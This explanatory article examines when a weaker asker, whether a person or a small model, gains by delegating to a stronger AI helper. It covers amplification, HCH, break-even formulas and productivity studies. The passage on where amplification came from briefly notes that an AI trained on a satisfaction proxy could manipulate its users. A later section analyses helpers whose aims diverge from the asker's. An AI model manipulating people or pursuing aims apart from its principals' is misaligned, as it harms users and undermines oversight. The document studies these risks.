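# When a weaker reasoner gains by asking a stronger one, and what explaining the question costs

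## The weaker asker, the stronger helper and the costs between them

Delegation to a stronger reasoner means handing parts of a hard task to a person or machine that can do them better, while keeping the overall task and the final decision on it. AI safety researchers study this because people increasingly rely on AI systems for work they could not have done themselves and cannot easily judge. Engineers use it to save money by having a cheap AI model call an expensive one, and theoretical computer scientists have an older version in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The weaker party can gain a lot this way, but it also has to put in effort, mostly before it asks the question and after it gets the answer.

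Suppose a city councillor has fifteen minutes before a committee votes on two designs for a transit system, each described in a hundred-page document. A transport planner would want a week to compare them properly. The councillor is not a planner, but has a capable AI on a laptop. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses a similar comparison to show how a big question can be split into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. These can be split further, since usefulness depends on which groups of passengers each design serves badly, on capacity, and on waiting times.

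The councillor is the asker, the weaker reasoner, who owns the task and decides what to accept. The AI is the helper, the stronger reasoner, which answers the asker's questions. A subproblem is a part of the task that the asker can pose and the helper can answer separately from the rest, such as "what would each design cost to maintain over thirty years?" The brief is the question plus all the context the helper receives with it. If the councillor sends the maintenance question without the documents, or forgets to mention that the city already owns a tram depot, the answer won't fit the city's situation.

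Today the helper is usually a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are mostly short words or parts of words, and the company that runs it typically charges by the token. It can take in only so many tokens at once, a limit called the context window. Anything missing from the window has to come from the model's training or from a search, if the asker has given it a way to do one. A model asked about a city's tram depot has learned plenty about tram maintenance in general, but probably nothing about that depot.

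AI helpers have only recently become able to do work that takes an expert a week. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

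Such tests make the arrangement look better than it is in one respect, because somebody has already written the brief. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified, and likens the people who attempt them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. It notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the project. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time in those companies' own work. Naam got about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted sixteen at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Missing context can hardly explain the whole gap, since workplace tasks also tend to lack a clear test of success, but a helper that does a week's work on a clean brief may do much less on the brief a busy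 person writes.

### What the asker lacks

An asker can be short of time, memory or skill, and a helper makes up for these to very different degrees.

The easiest case is help that adds only time. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that worked on delegating thought, isolates this case with a thought experiment. Someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question from a branch of physics they have never heard of. They will probably fail. The experiment then lets them delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are no cleverer and also have only fifteen minutes each, but who run so fast that every answer comes back immediately. The person can now get up to twenty-five hours of work done in fifteen minutes, but it is all beginner's work, done in fifteen-minute pieces, and they still have to write the questions and read the replies in real time.

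Shortage of memory yields too, if the material allows it. The councillor cannot hold two hundred pages in mind. Christiano and colleagues observe that answering a question about a long document takes an understanding of the entire document, whereas dividing the question may not. One of their test tasks is a neat case. The context is a permutation σ of 64 elements, a rule that sends every element to a place in the same set, and the question is where an element x ends up after many applications of the rule. An asker who wants the result of forty applications can ask for the result of twenty, and then ask for twenty more starting from the answer:

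σ⁴⁰(x) = σ²⁰(σ²⁰(x))

The asker never looks at the permutation as a whole. Christiano and colleagues only hope that questions about real documents will break down in the same way, into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the text.

Up to a point, people can make up for a lack of skill by spending more time. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. Someone with a fifteen-minute deadline doesn't have that time, but a strong helper can do the calculation for them, and the best AI agents carried out these calculations accurately. The asker still lacks the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk, gives the example of a patient deciding whether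 to have laser eye surgery. One expert says the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, another says the operation will pay for itself in ten years, and the patient knows too little about the surgery or the experts to choose between them. People consult experts because experts have more knowledge, context or capacity, but that same gap makes the experts' work hard to check.

The helper is not stronger at everything, either. By Faisal's account, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use, although the best came out "borderline above the bar". The asker is also usually the authority on their own priorities. The patient knows how much glasses bother them, and the councillor knows, or at least has to decide, how much disruption during construction is tolerable. "Weaker" here therefore means weaker at the task,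 and the asker often has facts and preferences that the helper needs and can't get any other way.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, who had been writing about amplification since at least 2016, was looking for a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Training requires some way of scoring a system's attempts. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but for these harder tasks developers tend to fall back on a stand-in that they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which a system could increase by manipulating its users.

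Amplification makes a reasoner more capable by letting it call on helpers while it works. Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert, X for the agent in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. Given a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, H thinks of another, and after a fixed number of these H writes an answer to Q. X then learns to produce such answers directly, a step called distillation, and the cycle starts again with a better X. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that people must be able to split a task into clear smaller components. For instance, they might split defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They must also be able to do the smallest pieces themselves, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

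The helpers in this scheme are copies of X, the agent in training. X starts by answering at random, so H does all the work at first. X then learns to give H's simple answers, H uses those answers to reach slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. Over many rounds, X becomes the stronger party and H becomes a coordinator. Christiano and colleagues expect that X might eventually take over even the task of finding useful subquestions.

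Someone who opens a commercial AI model in 2026 starts with a helper that is already strong. In the original scheme, X was supposed to learn what H considered a good answer by seeing how H put the pieces together over many rounds. The councillor's helper became strong in some other way, and the councillor has no such history with it to rely on.

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested five toy tasks, including the permutation task, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model they trained, X, learned almost as fast as a model that saw the correct answers. It used tens of thousands of example divisions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. This is decent evidence that learning to divide a task can take far fewer examples than learning to do it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting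 real tasks.

Ought made that open assumption its research programme. It used the term "factored cognition" for splitting a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by contributors who need not know the big picture. Each of the 100 assistants in the thought experiment might have 100 assistants of their own, and so on (Christiano calls the endless version HCH). The purpose was still oversight. Ought wanted machine learning to support deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to turn deliberation into training data was to record people deliberating in small, explicit steps.

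By 2019 Ought had also changed its assumptions about the helper. Christiano's copies of X learn only to solve the problem in front of them, so H doesn't have to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. The experts in the eye-surgery talk, however, care only about the score their answers receive. This assumption is much harsher, and probably more prudent for anyone whose helper comes from outside.

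### Five costs

Christiano and colleagues did not need collaboration to be efficient, because they used it for training. If ten copies of X working together do ten percent better than one, X can still learn from what the team produces. The councillor has only fifteen minutes, and ten times the effort for a ten percent better answer would take several times that long. Outside training, the help has to be worth its costs, which fall into five categories.

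1. Dividing: finding subproblems worth posing. The councillor has to notice that construction and maintenance are separate questions, and that disruption to existing bus routes belongs to neither.
2. Explaining: the time, words or tokens that go into a brief the helper can use. The tram depot goes here.
3. The helper's fee, in money or tokens, and also in waiting. METR finds AI agents typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At that rate a forty-hour job still runs for hours, so the councillor cannot simply send the whole comparison off as one question.
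4. Checking: what the asker spends on deciding whether to accept an answer.
5. Combining the answers, or repairing them when they don't fit. If one estimate covers ten years and the other thirty, somebody has to notice and ask again.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss many of the same costs as "delegation overhead", which includes negotiation, drawing up the contract, verification and the delegator's own reasoning. They conclude that below a certain level of complexity, a short, safe, low-stakes task is better done directly. Whether a given subproblem is above that level depends on how the five costs compare with the value of the help.

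Making one part of delegation easier can also make another part harder or more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that when an answer would be too subjective or too expensive to verify, the asker should split the task further, until a test or a proof can verify each piece. That makes checking easier, but the asker must divide more and write more briefs. A better helper may need less guidance and make fewer mistakes, but it usually charges more.

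### Three settings

How much each burden matters depends on who is asking whom. When a person asks an AI, the person's attention is scarce, and the fee is often trivial by comparison. Most of that attention goes to writing the brief and deciding whether to believe the reply. Much of what the person would need to explain has never been written down.

When a small language model sends a question to a large one, both work in tokens, and an engineer can price every step and repeat the exchange thousands of times. The small model might read a long document cheaply and send on only the difficult passage, which keeps the large model's fee down. But because the small model is weaker, it may leave out a paragraph the large model needs.

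The verifier and prover come from the theory of computation. The verifier is an asker with strictly limited computing power, and the prover is a helper with unlimited power that the verifier has no reason to trust. Both start from the same formal statement of the problem, so explaining it takes almost no effort and the main difficulty is checking the answer. If the problem is to find the factors of a 600-digit number, the prover can search for as long as necessary, and the verifier only has to multiply the two numbers it gets back and compare the result with the original. Tomašev and colleagues call delegation of this kind of task "trustless". They put open-ended research at the opposite end, where the delegator needs either a helper it can trust or a lot of expensive oversight. The councillor's question is much nearer to the research end. A theorem about verifiers and provers can show how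 little work checking might take in principle, but it leaves out the work of telling the helper about the depot.

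## Deciding whether a subproblem is worth handing over

An analyst on the council's staff could work out in about an hour what the trams would cost to maintain over thirty years. The AI on the analyst's laptop could give an answer in a minute or two, but the analyst would have to spend ten minutes explaining the depot and the labour contracts, then fifteen minutes checking the answer. If the answer were wrong, the analyst would still have to do the hour's work, so asking makes sense only if the AI is right often enough.

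### The break-even rule

Let S be what the asker would spend solving the subproblem alone, E the cost of explaining it, H the helper's fee and C the cost of checking, all in minutes. Let p be the probability that the helper's answer is right. Assume for now that checking always reveals a wrong answer, and that the asker then does the work by hand. The asker pays E, H and C every time, and pays S on top whenever the helper fails, so the expected cost of delegating is

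E + H + C + (1 − p)S

This is less than S when

p > (E + H + C) / S

For the analyst, S is 60, E is 10, C is 15, and H is close enough to zero to ignore. The threshold is 25/60, or about 42 percent. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, delegating takes 10 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes on average, against 60 for working alone. But it takes 25 minutes when the AI is right and 85 when it is wrong, so an analyst whose report is due in an hour might sensibly work alone.

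Handing over a task is easier to justify when the task is long. With the same 25 minutes of overhead, the helper must be right at least 83 percent of the time on a half-hour task, but only 4 percent of the time on a ten-hour task (though a ten-hour task usually takes longer to explain and check). By the same rule, spending ten more minutes explaining a one-hour task is worthwhile only if it raises p by at least 10/60, about 17 percentage points.

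One explanation can serve several questions. If the analyst has five tram lines to cost and the same background applies to all of them, the explaining averages only two minutes per question, and the threshold falls to (2 + 15)/60, or 28 percent. A helper that is right 35 percent of the time is then worth briefing for five lines, though not for one. With more lines the threshold approaches 25 percent, because the analyst still has to check every answer.

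### When a wrong answer gets through

Real checks miss things. Let d be the chance that the asker catches a wrong answer, and L the loss, again in minutes, if the asker doesn't. The expected cost becomes

E + H + C + (1 − p)[dS + (1 − d)L]

Suppose the analyst spends 200 minutes on corrections and apologies whenever a wrong maintenance figure reaches the committee. If the analyst catches 80 percent of wrong answers, delegating takes 51.4 minutes on average, including that time, and is still worthwhile. If the analyst catches only half, it takes 64 minutes, and the analyst should have done the sum alone. The helper is equally good in both cases, so only the checking changes the decision. With these numbers, delegating becomes worthwhile at a catch rate of just under 60 percent.

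Not checking would be worse, at 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 70 minutes. So once the analyst has asked, even a check that catches half the errors is worth fifteen minutes, although asking was a mistake. For something trivial, where a missed error wastes only 20 minutes, accepting the answer unread takes 16 minutes on average, and it makes no sense to spend 15 minutes looking for errors that take an hour to fix.

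The comparison so far favors working alone because the formula assumes the asker makes no mistakes. If the analyst would make a mistake one time in ten, and each mistake also wastes 200 minutes, working alone takes an average of 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 80 minutes. Delegating with the poor, fifty-percent check takes 67, so it is again the better choice.

### When the asker could never have done it

The councillor from the committee has no S. There is no "do it by hand" to fall back on, and if the helper fails, the councillor simply goes without. What matters then is V, the value of a right answer compared with having none. Delegating is worthwhile when

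pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L > E + H + C

With perfect checking, the middle term disappears and the threshold is (E + H + C)/V. If a right answer is worth 300 minutes of the councillor's effort, and asking and checking take 25, a helper that succeeds one time in five is worth asking, since the expected gain is 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes. The verifier who wants the factors of a 600-digit number can check perfectly, so wrong answers do no harm, because multiplication exposes all of them.

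If the councillor catches only half the wrong answers and loses 200 minutes for each one missed, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 200 = 80 minutes. This is more than the expected benefit, so the councillor would be better off with no answer. People who couldn't do a task themselves are often bad at judging whether it was done well, so a mediocre helper can do the most damage on hard tasks, where the possible gain is also greatest.

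### When the helper's time is scarce

The fee hardly matters in these examples because the AI is cheap. It matters a lot with a human expert, who can't spend the same hour answering anyone else's questions. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, built a model of firms on this fact. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. If everyone could see at once which problems were hard, those could go straight to the specialists.

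In a simple version of the model, with invented numbers, each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80 percent of them. An expert can solve 95 percent, including all the problems the workers can solve, and each question takes a tenth of the expert's day, whether or not the expert knows the answer. Fifty workers then produce ten questions a day, which is as many as one expert can handle. With the expert's help, the workers solve 47.5 problems a day on average instead of 40. Working alone, the expert would solve less than a tenth of a problem in the time a question takes, but answering the question solves three quarters of a problem on average.

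If workers can solve a share z of their problems and each question takes a share h of the expert's day, the expert can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. When a question takes a tenth of the day, an expert can support a hundred workers who solve 90 percent of their problems themselves, but only ten who forward everything. A person who asks a colleague something they could have worked out in five minutes is using time the colleague could have spent on someone else's question.

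Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this model. They assume computing power is abundant compared with human time, so people are the bottleneck whenever people and AI work together. In Garicano's firm, workers ration their questions to save the expert's time. An AI expert can answer everybody at once, so the limit is the time people have to write the questions and read the answers.

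In their model, who gains depends on what the AI is allowed to do. If it can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most, because they get help with hard problems and the AI doesn't compete with them for routine work. If it can also work on its own, total output is higher and the most knowledgeable people gain most. The least knowledgeable can then lose if the AI is only about as good as an ordinary worker, because they compete with it for work while the best human advisers switch to supervising AI. If the AI is more knowledgeable, the least knowledgeable people gain, since it can advise them cheaply.

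### What happened when people delegated

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, estimates something very close to the break-even rule for professional work. It collected 1,320 tasks, such as a legal memo or a sales forecast, from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, and studied 220 of the tasks closely. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, as far as possible without knowing which was which. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing finished work took 109. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, the break-even threshold is 109/404, or 27 percent.

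Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how many times faster a professional would be with each model than without it, so a figure below 1 is a slowdown. In one scenario, the professional tries the model once and redoes the task by hand if the result is unsatisfactory. In another, the professional keeps trying the model until a result is good enough.

| Model | Share of comparisons won against the human expert | One try, then redo by hand | Keep trying |
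|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times faster than the professionals worked, but the speed-up was 1.12 once reviewing and redoing were counted. Trying again saves more time with models above the threshold and wastes more with GPT-4o, which is below it. This is because someone who keeps trying needs 1/p drafts and reviews on average, and the total time for these falls below S at the same value of p as before. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later attempts to go better, because the professional can correct the instructions, but a model that has failed a task once may also fail it again.

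These are estimates, since nobody timed professionals doing their jobs this way, and they leave out two terms in the rule, E and L. They omit E because OpenAI had the instructions ready. With GPT-5, the one-try method saved only 44 minutes per task, so a professional who needed 45 minutes to write the instructions would have saved no time. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length on average, GPT-5's work got worse. The estimates also omit L. Experts judged about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing entries to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and the calculation doesn't count the harm from missing one.

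However, the standard of success was strict, because the model had to beat an experienced professional. The most common verdict on GPT-5's losing entries was "acceptable but weaker", and only about 29 percent of those verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If acceptable work is enough, a professional would have to redo fewer than a fifth of the tasks, and the same formula gives a speed-up of roughly two.

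Newer models clear the threshold comfortably on these tasks. *Management as AI superpower* (Mollick, 2026) applies the same reasoning to GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the experts 72 percent of the time. Allowing an hour for checking, Mollick estimates an average saving of three hours out of seven, which is about right if writing the instructions takes another hour. But these tasks are self-contained and come with good instructions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

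People seem to be poor at estimating the numbers that the break-even rule needs. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source programmers do tasks from their own projects and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers could have ignored the AI whenever it wasn't worth the trouble, so the slowdown suggests that they were misjudging the break-even point. They also didn't notice the slowdown, and METR (2026) reports that they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

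METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time the ten who had taken part before were 18 percent faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. The true gain is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those asked said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Becker and colleagues therefore call the data unreliable and are redesigning the experiment.

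The programmers' choice of tasks to hold back is informative if they judged those tasks correctly, and there is some evidence that they did. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6 percent speed-up overall, but 12 percent on the tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. So people can tell to some extent which tasks to hand over, even if they exaggerate how much they gain.

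Self-reports are much more optimistic. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. The difference makes sense if easily available help leads people to take on tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a polished dashboard for data nobody urgently needs. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

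Output at AI companies has gone up. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents at least doubled how much a researcher there gets done, though others at METR disagree. Lines of code are a better measure of how much work people handed over than of its value.

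METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the latest follow-up, describes a pilot that gave every participant an AI model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without one. Participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A better helper can evidently save the asker a lot of time. Because the pilot had no group without AI, it doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working alone.

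### Why not hand over the whole task?

If the helper is better at the task, it seems perverse to put the weaker reasoner in charge of it. Goedecke (2026), in *Just pick the smarter model*, argues that people should nearly always use the smartest model they can afford. That may also be cheaper, because a model that costs five times as much per token but needs a tenth of the tokens halves the bill. A more serious objection to having the weaker reasoner choose what to ask is that people often don't know what their problem is. They may think they have a bug that sometimes stops users signing up, when the real problem is an overloaded database and code that works only by accident. An asker who hands over only the signup bug will get an answer that leaves the database overloaded.

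One reply is that using the strongest model on easy work is wasteful. Goedecke makes an exception for bulk data processing and large mechanical rewrites. *Joules-to-GDP* (Hartley, Hennessy and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of the work minus the cost of running the AI, per unit of energy, across the 220 GDPval tasks. It found that always using the most capable model can produce less total value from the same energy budget.

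The stronger model can also be the one in charge. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested a setup in which a strong, expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, leads every task and writes the final answer, but hands legwork such as searching files and running tests to a small model on a local computer. The strong model solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks whether it worked alone or with the small one, but delegating cut the cost from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. On 694 search questions, it got 663 right either way, at 41 percent of the cost when delegating. Delegating also made the work slower, with the typical long programming task taking 38 minutes instead of 25.

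The small models could not have led these tasks. Working alone on 30 of the programming tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model solved five and the 2-billion-parameter model solved none. Yet they did almost equally well as assistants, because the strong model chose narrow jobs for them and decided which of their answers to believe. Without a short instruction on what to delegate, the strong model solved only 22 tasks with the 2-billion-parameter assistant, seven fewer than it solved alone. About three fifths of the saving came from the instruction rather than from the cheaper assistant.

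The overhead matters even here. On tasks that the strong model could finish in fewer than 25 calls, delegating cut the typical cost to about 60 percent of what it was without delegation, but it made 11 percent of those tasks more expensive. On tasks of more than 200 calls, delegating cut the typical cost to about a quarter and made none of them more expensive. This fits the break-even rule, because a large S makes the overhead easier to recover.

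So when two models can see the same files, Goedecke is mostly right, and the stronger model should lead. It can give the weaker model the easy parts and use its own judgement to guard against bad answers. The remaining replies apply mainly when the asker is a person or acts for one.

People know things that the helper doesn't. Ide and Talamàs's model ranks everyone's knowledge on one scale, so anyone higher up can solve everything that those below can. *The Turing Valley (2024)* drops that assumption. When knowledge has several dimensions and is hard to write down, a person and an AI can solve problems together that neither could solve alone. A councillor who handed over the entire transit decision would first have to explain which neighbourhoods have already put up with years of roadworks and how much more they will tolerate. If the councillor asks only about maintenance costs, they can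 skip that explanation and still use what they know when making the final decision. The narrower question also helps protect sensitive background, since tasks that need a lot of context expose more private information, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

Some decisions also belong to a particular person. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and they want tighter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade. The councillor was elected and has to answer to voters for the choice between the two designs, even if the AI compares them well. The councillor therefore has a reason not to hand over the steps that determine the choice.

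### How closely the helper's aims must match

The helper may also want something different from what the asker wants. People often delegate to such helpers anyway. A financial adviser charges fees the client would rather not pay, but the client may still do better than by investing alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement an asker can tolerate, depending on how much the asker hands over.

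Herrmann and colleagues start with an asker willing to let the helper make any decision. This is demanding even if both want the same things, because whenever the asker learns that the helper expects a payoff of at least t from something, the asker must come to expect at least t from it too. They call this condition total trust.

If the two may want different things, there is a further condition. Write u for the asker's utility (a number for how good an outcome is) and V for the helper's. Let K stand for full knowledge of what the helper believes and wants. Under some technical assumptions about the available actions, the asker can rationally delegate every decision only if, for any two actions a and b,

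if E_asker[u(a) | K] > E_asker[u(b) | K], then E_helper[V(a)] > E_helper[V(b)]

In words, if the asker knew the helper's mind completely and still preferred a to b, the helper would have to prefer a as well. The helper may know far more than the asker does now, but the two can't disagree about any pair of actions once the asker knows everything in the helper's mind, which amounts to near-perfect alignment.

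The condition is much weaker for a limited set of decisions. For example, an asker thinks rain is 50 percent likely and must accept or refuse a bet on it. The helper will say either 60 percent or 40 percent, but the asker believes the helper is too timid, so that "60" means certain rain and "40" means none. The asker should let the helper decide about the bet whatever the odds, because the helper leans the right way and will never do worse than the asker would alone. They can still disagree about what to do once the forecast is known. If a bet costs 0.90 and pays 1 if it rains, a helper who says 60 percent will refuse it, while an asker who had heard that forecast would accept.

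The theorem concerns ideal reasoners with consistent beliefs and preferences, which neither people nor language models are. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this makes their result a lower bound, since trusting an opaque system with everything can only be harder. The theorem also covers every decision in a rich set of possible decisions, so it doesn't rule out handing over one large task. The size of a task matters less than the range of choices the helper can make along the way, and a capable helper may find options the asker would never have had. An AI with a slight preference for modern-looking trams could safely work out a thirty-year maintenance bill that the analyst can check, but that preference would matter much more if the AI were choosing the design.

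## Dividing a task into questions for the helper

The councillor wants to keep the choice between the two transit designs and hand as much of the remaining work as possible to an AI. But the AI can't start until somebody turns that work into questions, and the councillor has to pick the first ones before knowing what the answers will look like.

The asker, much like the human expert in amplification, poses a subquestion, reads the answer, and then either asks another or completes the original task. Each new question may depend on the last answer. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with simpler procedures and builds up to this one.

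### From a single answer to a tree

In the taxonomy, every worker is again a person with fifteen minutes. Let x be the task, n the number of times the system may call on someone, and f(x, n) the answer it produces. H stands for the human again here, not for the helper's fee. The simplest system gives the task to one person and returns whatever they write:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This only solves problems that someone can solve in fifteen minutes. The next system passes the task down a line of people. Each of them gets the previous person's notes and knows how many people are still to come. With three people,

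f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost H is the first person, who starts from a blank page, and the outermost is the last, who writes the answer. The total thinking time can now be as long as anyone likes, but everything the group has worked out must fit into notes short enough that the next person can read them and still have time to add something.

The third system lets people ask each other questions:

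f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

The second term means that the person can call on others, who can call on others in turn, as long as the total stays within n. Ought's example is 351 × 5019. The person at the top asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. They can work out 1 × 5019 without help, so they next ask for the sum of the three numbers and get 1,761,669. Each question goes to a different person, who can split it further but sees only that question. The person who adds the three numbers therefore doesn't know that the sum is part of a multiplication.

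In this system a person's part in the work ends when they reply, so one badly chosen question near the top can spoil the whole answer. Ought also describes a version in which every page stays open. Each page starts with the answer "I don't know", and people take turns improving it. When someone changes an answer, the system marks the page that relied on it as out of date. This lets people repair a poor division later, but the system needs a way to choose which page to work on next.

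### HCH and what it leaves out

With no limit on n, the third system becomes HCH, the endless tree of assistants mentioned earlier. The name is short for "humans consulting HCH", and everyone in the tree is a copy of the same person. HCH gives a fairly precise meaning to "what this person would say with unlimited help from themselves", but it leaves out much of the effort that delegation takes.

In HCH, answers arrive instantly, as in the thought experiment with 100 assistants. Real people would spend their fifteen minutes waiting for answers, so Ought considers three solutions. The first is to pause the clock, but this gives the person extra time to think. The second is to have them write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, but then they can't react to what they learn. Ought prefers the third, which is to pause the clock and then give the page to someone new, who knows only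 what is written on it.

The copies are also unlimited. In a real system, Ought would give each person a budget of calls. The person would decide how many calls each subquestion could use and get back any left over.

The copies also share a background. A copy of the councillor already knows about the tram depot and the years of roadworks, so a one-line question may be enough. Much of the effort of explaining a question therefore doesn't show up in HCH, even though every copy still has to write its own questions. HCH also assumes that hard thinking can be done in fifteen-minute pieces, which researchers dispute.

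### A tree of 156 people

Suppose the councillor could use such a tree, with three levels below the top and five subquestions from everyone except the people at the bottom. The councillor asks five people, who ask 25, who ask 125:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

The councillor's five questions might be about construction costs, running costs, passengers, disruption and risks. The person who gets running costs might ask about wages, vehicles, power, the depot and the track. The person who gets the track might ask how many kilometres each design needs, or how fast rails wear out on tight curves. A budget of 155 calls covers all this. The councillor gives 31 to each of the five people, each of whom uses one and gives six to each of the five people they ask.

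Say that every brief is 200 words long and every answer 100. Anyone above the bottom level reads one brief and five answers, or 700 words, which takes about three minutes. People at the bottom read only 200. Altogether they read

31 × 700 + 125 × 200 = 46,700 words

One more level raises the total to 234,200 words. With ten levels below the top, about 12 million people would read 3.7 billion words between them. Each new level multiplies the total by about five, but nobody reads more than 700 words.

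For the individual, writing is the bigger burden. Anyone above the bottom level writes five briefs and one answer, or 1,100 words, which takes 27 minutes at forty words a minute. Fitting this into fifteen minutes would mean cutting each brief to about 80 words, and would still leave no time to think. The tree is also slow. If people on the same level work in parallel and take fifteen minutes each, the councillor gets an answer after about an hour. One person doing all 156 jobs would take 39 hours.

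If a language model fills every position except the top one, most of the reading and writing becomes quick and cheap. The councillor still has their own share of the work, mostly the five briefs. A strong helper may be able to answer the councillor's five questions without dividing them further, so how far to divide the task depends on how strong the helper is.

### How large a question should be

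The council's analyst needs a full comparison of running costs and can ask for it in one question, in five or in 25. With invented but plausible numbers, the analyst's time might look like this:

| Questions | Writing briefs | Checking | Combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | 60 min | 0 min | 70 min |
| 5 | 20 min | 30 min | 10 min | 60 min |
| 25 | 50 min | 25 min | 20 min | 95 min |

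The analyst can look up the length of track on one page of the design, but can't quickly tell whether a complete cost comparison is right. Five questions are best in this example, counting the time to write the extra briefs and combine the answers. If the analyst's AI were reliable enough that the full comparison needed only half an hour of checking, asking one question would take 40 minutes, less than either alternative.

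Another advantage of large questions is that a strong helper may notice things the asker didn't know to ask about. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) describes a programming task on which one model planned a repair and another carried it out. The repair worked only in a run where the second model added a parameter missing from the plan. A narrower instruction might have kept it from adding the parameter.

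Dividing a task too finely can also create unnecessary work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single AI agents with teams under matched computing budgets. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team with a director split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory. On crafting tasks like this, teams with a director succeeded half as often as single agents. They did 81 percent better than single agents on financial analysis, where separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations. Such teams used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent on average, so an asker has good reason to follow the divisions already present in the task.

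A weaker helper needs smaller and more explicit questions. Liu found that when GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got a broad instruction, it often described what it planned to do, and that it was reliable only with one specific job at a time. Yet when the helper had to follow instructions exactly, the system solved only 26 of 50 programming tasks, because some of the instructions rested on wrong guesses about the code. It solved 27 when the helper decided the details throughout, and 32 when the helper had some freedom at first and got exact corrections if that failed. Identical runs can give different results, so Liu treats these figures as a rough guide.

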